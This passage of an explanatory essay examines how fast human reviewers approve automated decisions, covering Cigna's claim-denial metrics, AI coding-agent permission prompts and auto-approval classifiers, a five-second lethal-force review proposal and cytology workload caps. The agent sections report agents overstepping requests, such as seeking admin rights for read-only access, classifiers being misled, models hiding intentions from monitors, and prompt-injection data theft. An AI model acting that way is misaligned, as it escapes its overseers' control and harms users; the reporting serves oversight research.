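An employer can time every decision exactly but can usually afford to check only a sample for accuracy. Suppose an auditor rechecks 50 of a moderator's decisions each week against a target of 98% accuracy, which allows one mistake. A moderator who is right 95% of the time would still meet the target in about 28% of weeks, and one who is right 98% of the time would miss it in about 26%. Speed figures are therefore much more convenient for a manager who wants a clear ranking of staff.

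*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly spreadsheet that the health insurer Cigna shared with more than 70 of its medical directors, the doctors who decide whether to pay for treatment. The spreadsheet listed a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve expensive treatment in advance). Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, who was a medical director there for more than 16 years, said it was the most they were supposed to take.

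The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a percentage that one of Day's managers called productivity. Cigna would not explain the calculation, but the reporters found a formula that exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors:

score = (cases × handle time, added up over all types of case) ÷ hours worked

A doctor who spent an eight-hour day on prior authorisations had to decide 120 of them, or one every four minutes, to score 100%. A doctor who took eight minutes over each scored 50%. In October 2020, Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. If she handled only prior authorisations, a score of 70% required 84 decisions a day, at an average of 5.7 minutes each.

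The figure measured both a doctor's speed and the share of her time spent on medical decisions. A doctor who took twice as long over every case would score half as much for the same hours of review. Cigna disputes that the figure measured speed and says it reflected how much of a doctor's time was spent on medical decisions rather than meetings or training. The formula partly supports this, since a doctor of average speed who spent 30% of her hours in meetings would score 70%.

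Cigna also says doctors' pay did not depend on handle times, but in a 2019 email Day's boss told her that transaction volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. The email is better evidence of what doctors believed at the time than Cigna's later response to reporters.

Day's slower reviews caught errors made by the nurses who prepared the files. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's. Day said this mistake would have led Cigna to refuse the baby's epilepsy evaluation. Another nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the patient's injury was in the hip. A doctor could find such mistakes only by reading the records. Day said she asked how often doctors' decisions were overturned on appeal, and nobody would tell her.

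A speed target can also favour one decision over the other. Day and another former medical director said that denying a request was quickest, because the doctor could paste in reasons the nurse had already written. Cigna replied that denials take longer than approvals because they require a deeper review. Both may be right, since the former doctors were describing denials that nobody examined closely. For example, if the handle time is four minutes, a doctor who agrees with the nurse in two minutes scores 200%, while one who takes ten minutes to overrule her scores 40%.

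### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's doctors decided some claims far faster. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills Cigna for certain tests or treatments, software compares the procedure with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as a reason for it. If they match, Cigna pays the claim. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a medical director to sign the denial.

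This is an approval gate for denials, so the catch rate is the share of wrongful denials that the medical director stops. Company documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000.

The doctors used *batch signing*, in which a reviewer approves a group of decisions with one action. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna has said that each claim gets an individual review and that a doctor receives no more than 50 at once, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

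The average review time for claims signed in a batch is the total time divided by the number of claims. At 1.2 seconds each, 50 claims take one minute. A doctor might use that minute to examine five claims for 12 seconds each and sign the other 45 unread. If she chose the five at random and spotted every error in them, she would catch 10% of wrongful denials on average. She could instead scan a list of codes and notice an odd one. But she could not read 50 patients' records, because 1.2 seconds is enough time to read only about five words.

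| Work | Seconds per item | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook flags, eight-hour day | 144 | Volume divided by staff |
| Facebook flags, five hours a day and five days a week | 64 | Volume divided by staff |
| Cigna prior authorisation | 240 | Company's handle time |
| PxDx, the director with 121,000 denials | At most 9.5 | Assumes 40 eight-hour days on nothing else |
| PxDx average | 1.2 | Company documents |
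| PxDx, by a former doctor's account | 0.2 | 10 seconds for 50 claims |

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other. The director's total still supports the claim that reviews were very short, because even if she had done no other work for two months, she would have averaged less than ten seconds a claim.

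Giving Cigna's doctors more time to review the same information might have achieved little. Cigna says they considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Comparing the procedure and diagnosis with the policy mostly repeats the software's check. It can't reveal that the treating doctor chose an incomplete code, or that a patient needed a test for a reason the policy doesn't list.

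Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although his doctor had used the test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

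### Why the reviews were so short

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that individual reviews would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Spending four minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of about 63 doctors working full time for the two months. At 1.2 seconds each, they took 100 hours in total.

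Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, and it added the test. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so the denials would save money only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

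### The company's defence and the lawsuits

Cigna says critics have misunderstood PxDx, which it calls a simple sorting tool. In response to the reporting, Cigna (2023) said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, and only after patients had received them, so it denied nobody care. It added that doctors in its network should not bill patients for claims PxDx denies. According to a Cigna fact sheet, the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the rest can be resubmitted with a corrected code or appealed.

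These points limit the harm a wrongful denial can do, but they don't show that doctors reviewed the denials. The 94% are claims that no doctor needed to see. Cigna's fact sheet does not give the relevant figure, which is how many of the remaining 6% a medical director decided to pay after all.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its PxDx system cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny and that the patients' insurance plans did not forbid its use. The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna said it had kept that promise because doctors used the system to issue the denials.

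*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected that reading. The judge held that the promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling matches the European regulators' view of token involvement. It does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because the judge had to accept the patients' description of PxDx as true at that stage.

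The court also dismissed the six patients' claims for the denied benefits, because none of them had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three could not challenge PxDx at all, because Cigna's records indicated that it had refused their insurance claims by other means. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary.

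A third named patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Witnesses have been testifying under oath, which may produce better figures for review times. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over whether the patients can represent a wider class run until March 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

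### What appeals reveal about review quality

An appeal sends a decision to a second reviewer, but when few people appeal, the share of appeals that succeed can be a very misleading measure of how good the first review was. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Suppose 1,000 people receive denials, 50 appeal and 40 of them win. The reversal rate is 80%, but nobody has checked the other 950 denials. Based on the appeals alone, the share of the 1,000 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4%, if all 950 were correct, to 99%, if none were.

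People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which makes the reversal rate on appeal higher than the true error rate. But some people with good cases give up because the bill is small or the process is tiring. In other cases, the doctor absorbs the cost or resubmits the claim with a better code, so no one appeals. Social media users have similar reasons not to contest the removal of a post.

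A low reversal rate doesn't show that the first decisions were right, because the second reviewer may repeat the mistake, as the second Cigna doctor did with van Terheyden. A careful reviewer can also be reversed because the system didn't show her everything, as when a patient later sends in a record that the first doctor never had.

To estimate its error rate, an insurer or platform would have to draw a random sample of all its decisions, including uncontested ones, and give independent reviewers the full file and plenty of time. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 400 denials would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Reviewing 400 denials would be a small task for a company that issues 300,000 in two months.

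### When a fast review is enough

Many items are simple, and slow decisions can hurt people. A moderator can recognise a copy of a known terrorist video almost at once, and every extra minute in the queue lets more people see it. Cigna makes a similar argument about prior authorisations, where a patient may be waiting for treatment. A rule requiring five minutes of review per item would lengthen both queues without improving the easy decisions.

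This defence works when the reviewer can see enough to settle the case and can set aside difficult ones without penalty. A moderator can judge a nude photograph quickly if the rules ban all nudity. If the rules allow medical or news images, she may need the caption and the rest of the conversation. Mistakes should also be reversible before they do much harm. A platform can restore a holiday photograph a day later with little harm, but it needs to restore a candidate's post before the election.

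Delay is a weak argument against longer reviews of PxDx denials, because the patients had already had their tests and the software paid matching claims without waiting for a doctor. Cost is a better argument. Muney said extra reviewers add to the price of medicine, and Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

An insurer could save the same money by openly letting software issue the denials, with an easy way to correct the code. It would have to stop telling patients that a doctor had made the decision. California's SB 1120 prohibits such automated denials when they are based on medical necessity, because a licensed professional must consider the patient's own circumstances. If that review costs more than a blood test is worth, the insurer can still pay the claim, as Cigna did with the nerve test before 2014.

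## Permission prompts from AI agents

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who were scored on how many cases they cleared, developers are not scored on how many permission prompts they clear. A developer who answers an AI agent's prompt in a second usually does so because it has interrupted work she wants to finish.

### What a prompt shows and what approval allows

In a coding agent, a language model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. One session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Under that rule, editing twelve files once each and running a test after every edit produces 24 prompts.

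A prompt usually displays the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it, and then searched it for the old and new words. One option was to approve it and stop all further prompts about `sed -i`, a command that edits files. A user who chose this option to save a few seconds would not have been asked to review any later edits made with that command.

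Even a short command may not reveal its effects. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. A developer could study the command for an hour without learning that the script deletes her documents. The speed-accuracy curve for such a prompt therefore levels off at low accuracy. Researchers have begun to test displays that show an action's consequences instead.

### The planted-command experiment

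Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor and compared them with the classifier in Claude Code's *auto mode*, in which a model answers most permission prompts in place of the user. The vendor changed only the text of one prompt to show a dangerous command, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and they refused the command only 13.6% of the time.

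| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the classifier. A system that stopped a command whenever either a tester or the classifier objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They refused six, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

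Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the habituation that shortened doctors' responses to repeated alerts. But testers who click quickly may get through more prompts in the same time, so the late results may include more people who were careless from the start.

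Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so the 5% is hard to interpret. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers refused them at the same rate, their d′ fell from about 0.9 early on to about 0.2, close to guessing, after 50 prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and some may also have assumed that no action on a test machine could do much harm. Anthropic was also assessing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

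The published results also omit review times, which would help distinguish testers who clicked within a second from those who read the command and misjudged it.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. They refused 59.6% of those seven and about 6% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

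Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and supervising was the participants' only task. More than a third of the actions overstepped, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Some of their approvals may also have reflected real preferences. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

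A second group of 44 people saw only the ten actions that a model had not already cleared, including all seven that overstepped. They spent longer on each decision, about 12 seconds, but refused 53.9% of the overstepping actions, no better than the first group. Seeing fewer prompts did not make them more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few for habituation to matter much.

### Why users approve almost everything

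In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 account, and 97% according to its August account. The refusal rate therefore fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

An automated reviewer can approve an even larger share. In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called Auto-review uses a second agent to judge requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it processes every request, yet approved 99.1% of them in a sample of OpenAI's internal use.

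Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands, and the whole gap could arise because a plan contains more decisions. A user who pays the same attention to every step, and has a 3% chance of objecting to each, would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

Rejecting a plan is also easier than refusing a command, which interrupts a task already under way. The agent hasn't started work on the plan, and sending it back with a comment is an ordinary way to improve it. A user who has approved a plan also has less reason to object to the commands that carry it out.

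Users may also rely on other controls. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupted it more often. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of survey respondents said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. A developer who intends to read the finished code can sensibly approve individual edits without reading them. Reading the code later doesn't protect her from a command that sends a password to a stranger, because the leak leaves no trace in the code and she can't undo it.

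Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still seem to approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

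Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and grow tired of more prompts.

People may also overestimate how carefully they read. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the planted command, and presumably more would have if nearly half had read it carefully. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another said they had stopped caring after many similar requests. The researchers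 warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. A permission prompt appears before the command runs, so there is no visible failure yet to alert the user.

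### Rules that switch the prompts off

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

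OpenAI found similar behaviour among its own staff. A "sizable minority" allowed every command that begins with `python`, and one settings file contained a permanent approval for a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. By contrast, when Yan let a third group write rules in advance, most of the rules required the agent to keep asking for permission.

A single approval of a broad rule covers thousands of later actions, most of which the user can't foresee. Those actions no longer trigger prompts, so the 97% approval rate describes only the prompts that still appear.

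Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports describe agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, and weaknesses that could lead to such harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, a prompt did not make the command's effects clear; six involved both. The harm was irreversible in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered.

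People are more likely to post about disasters than about bad commands they refused, so the reports can't show how often review works. They do suggest two separate problems. Users who turned the prompts off had no chance to catch the error, and those who saw an uninformative prompt might have missed it even after reading every word.

### How a classifier takes the user's place

Auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. Actions that only read files go ahead immediately, as do edits inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest permission rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

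The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and removed the results because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. Without this information, the classifier can't determine, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel a particular job looked up the job's number or invented it.

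When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A mistaken block therefore usually leads the agent to try again without interrupting the user. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

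In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where commands can run without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases of an agent going too far. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They add that it can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

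Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of real overstepping actions, or about nine out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so attentive people can catch errors of this kind.

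### Limits that the user never stated

The classifier's difficulty with consent is much more serious when a request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many requests left out a limit that was in the answer key, such as deleting only the user's own files.

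The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. In these products, the rates at which they blocked permitted and out-of-scope actions did not differ significantly, so there was little evidence that they distinguished between the two on these tasks.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limit, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

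| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Limit stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from the first test because the checkers did not always give the same answers. On three occasions, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

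For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any earlier output contained the rule that prohibited them. A stronger model can't apply a rule it hasn't been given, and switching to stronger models did not reliably reduce misses. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with a stronger model, but only because that model declined to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts.

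These tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so the results don't estimate how often the checkers fail in everyday work. They do support part of an argument by Wang and colleagues, who think people must remain involved because the prompt always leaves out some of what the user wants. A model that reviews another model may also fall for the same attack. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that all 21 systems they surveyed kept people involved in security decisions in some way.

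The argument for asking the user what she wants is stronger than the argument for asking her to approve each command. She knows she wanted only her own files deleted, but she can apply that when approving a command only if the prompt shows who owns the files and she reads it. She could state the limit in one sentence at the start.

### Making automated approval the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026, though users who had already chosen another mode could keep it. A later version extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

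Automated scripts, which run with nobody present, are an exception. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that in recent versions of Claude Code, these scripts start in manual mode unless someone has set another mode. Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval, unless the developer has set up a rule or another program to approve it.

To support the new default, Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

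This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but it has a selection problem. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though the two modes are equally safe. Users also choose their own mode, and those who work on critical systems may prefer manual approval, which would make manual sessions look worse.

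Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against such attacks, and none of the firm's 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against similar models, so most of the protection in that test came from the models rather than the classifier.

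Willison wants more independent evidence. He describes an attack in which a software package tells the agent to run a second package, which then steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person at a permission prompt would also struggle to stop it, because the command would look like an ordinary step in running the tests. Willison would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a mistaken approval does less damage.

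Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. In March, the company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment does not contradict this advice, because it measured how people review a dangerous command among many routine prompts, not a few changes they already know are risky.

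## Minimum review times, forced pauses and workload limits

An organisation that requires a person to approve automated decisions can try to stop reviewers from answering too quickly. A *minimum review time* holds back an approved action until a set time has passed. A *forced pause* disables the approve button for a set time, as some security dialogs do. A *workload limit* caps how many items one person may review in a day.

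Suppose a developer's agent asks to delete a folder, and her employer wants her to spend 30 seconds reviewing the request. Under a minimum review time, she can approve it after one second and go back to her email, and the agent deletes the folder 29 seconds later unless she cancels. Under a forced pause, she can't answer the prompt until the 30 seconds are up, though she can look elsewhere while she waits. A workload limit of 960 prompts in eight hours gives her an average of 30 seconds for each, but she can still answer any one of them in a second.

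A reviewer catches an error only if she looks, recognises what is wrong and acts on it, and each of these rules helps with a different step. A minimum review time mostly helps her to act, because it lets her withdraw a hasty approval. A forced pause makes her more likely to look, because she gains nothing by clicking at once. A workload limit gives her more time to recognise subtle errors. None of these rules shows her more evidence or gives her the authority to refuse.

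### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack that follows. As worded, the requirement would let an operator approve in the first second and wait out the other four.

ARI derives its five-second figure from a lower and an upper bound. Below about three seconds, it argues, people can't build minimal awareness of a situation. They keep learning quickly until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. Past about ten seconds, waiting may have real drawbacks.

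The lower bound comes from the experiment by Lu and colleagues on drivers' awareness of traffic. They tested clips of three and seven seconds but none in between, so they did not measure what people know after five. ARI itself describes awareness as three steps: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A driver has to judge a car's speed to project where it is going, and participants were still getting better at judging speed in the longest clips. At best, the experiment suggests that five seconds is enough to notice most objects in a simple scene.

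For the upper bound, ARI cites research on combat identification that found identification was significantly worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. But a reviewer who waits ten seconds in front of a live display gets ten more seconds of new information, which can help, as it probably would have in the Tornado case. The research is a reason to keep displays up to date, but it doesn't show that a review should take less than ten seconds.

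ARI also cites the loss of the Tornado, repeating the doubtful claim that the crew had less than ten seconds. Even if true, that claim would weaken the case for a five-second minimum, because ARI states in its paper that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it. In its shorter article, ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would not fix this problem, but says it could make a fix possible.

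The proposal excludes defences that must fire at once. ARI names Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles within milliseconds. Commanders could also waive the minimum for other missions if they notified Congress. Trophy would be useless with a five-second wait, so some exclusion is necessary. But whether an exclusion applies can depend on what the computer reports, which may be wrong. Patriot reported a missile before it shot down each of the two friendly aircraft in 2003, so an exclusion for missile defence could have covered both launches.

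With those exclusions, the minimum would mostly apply to decisions that aren't urgent, for which five seconds is very short. ARI keeps the number low partly because an adversary whose weapons fire at machine speed would have an advantage over a slower force. This concern matters little for fixed targets. The proposal would allow but not require commanders and the armed services to set longer minimums, for example where many civilians are present.

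The proposed five-second minimum would let one person approve 5,760 targets in an eight-hour shift. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was already taking four times that long.

ARI accepts that time is "a necessary but insufficient condition". Operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. This is a fair reply, because a minimum review time can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent every bad approval. It would matter most for future weapons that leave operators even less time, which ARI expects AI to bring, but it would change nothing about a review like the one the Israeli officer described.

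The proposal is also meant to make human approval the legal default, so that anyone who wanted a fully autonomous attack would have to justify it. Congress could do this by requiring approval without specifying a review time. In June, ARI (2026) and two allied groups asked for something close to that in a letter to the armed services committees. They wrote that an operator should approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", but didn't specify a number of seconds.

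### What people see while they wait

A pause may work better if it comes before the machine's answer appears. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

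Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The researchers included the wait because Park and colleagues (2019) had found that a slow algorithm improved users' accuracy.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

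| Design | Followed the AI's mistake | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The slower designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people who had no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, the slower designs barely changed accuracy (57% compared with 56%). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, this implies that participants using the slower designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. That gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, it is a drawback similar to a higher false stop rate.

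The figures combine all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a 30-second wait achieves by itself. Participants could also see the meal while they waited, which gave them a chance to form their own answer before seeing the AI's.

A prompt that locks the approve button during a forced pause usually shows the machine's proposal from the start. The reviewer may then spend the pause finding reasons to agree with the proposal, or let her mind wander.

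An insurer could copy the more promising arrangement by showing a doctor the patient's file for a minute before the software's recommendation appears. This is harder with a shell command, because the command itself is what the developer has to review.

### A block that delayed treatment

A stronger barrier can stop people who have good reason to go ahead. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding.

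The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment. These four delays don't show that the alert did more harm than good, since it may also have prevented bleeding in other patients. But the researchers had a duty to the patients in the trial, and they could observe the delays but not any bleeding the alert had prevented.

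The trial shows that the harm a barrier does depends heavily on the most urgent cases. It is not an argument against alerts in general, since the review found that almost all the alerts it covered improved prescribing. Blocking an urgent prescription can harm a patient, but a one-minute pause before an insurer refuses to pay for a past blood test harms nobody. A hospital can let doctors bypass the block in an emergency, but if any doctor can claim an emergency with one click, the bypass may become as automatic as the overrides it was meant to replace.

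### Why the United States limits cervical slides

The closest legal precedent for a workload limit comes from cervical cancer screening. A *cytotechnologist* examines slides of cervical cells from Pap tests under a microscope and flags any slide on which she finds abnormal cells for a more senior specialist to check. The laboratory can usually report the other slides as normal without a second review. Her catch rate is the share of abnormal slides that she flags.

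In November 1987, a Wall Street Journal headline described "Pap mills" whose staff had an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, says the story helped bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, the law behind today's screening limit. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist Paxton interviewed, said some laboratories had paid cytotechnologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

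The rule, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lets one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours. Examining 100 slides in eight hours allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may examine at most 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all the laboratories where they work.

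Under the rule, laboratories also must not use the maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on how accurate her work has been, and reassess it at least every six months. Before reporting results, the laboratory must have a qualified person recheck at least 10% of the cervical cases that cytotechnologists judged normal. It must also record how many slides each person examined and the hours spent examining them.

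Little evidence supports the number. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes it to expert consensus. Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers were "decided upon without any scientific backing". She thought a laboratory should first decide what share of abnormal slides it wants to catch. If it can reach 95% only at 40 slides a day, she said, it should set the limit at 40, which would allow 12 minutes per slide.

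A later federal study timed 102 cytotechnologists. Gutierrez notes that the median time for examining a whole slide was close to the 4.8 minutes implied by the cap. The result shows that people can work at that pace, but not how many abnormal cells they miss. The cytotechnologists had been working under the cap, which may have affected their speed.

### How machine-assisted slides count

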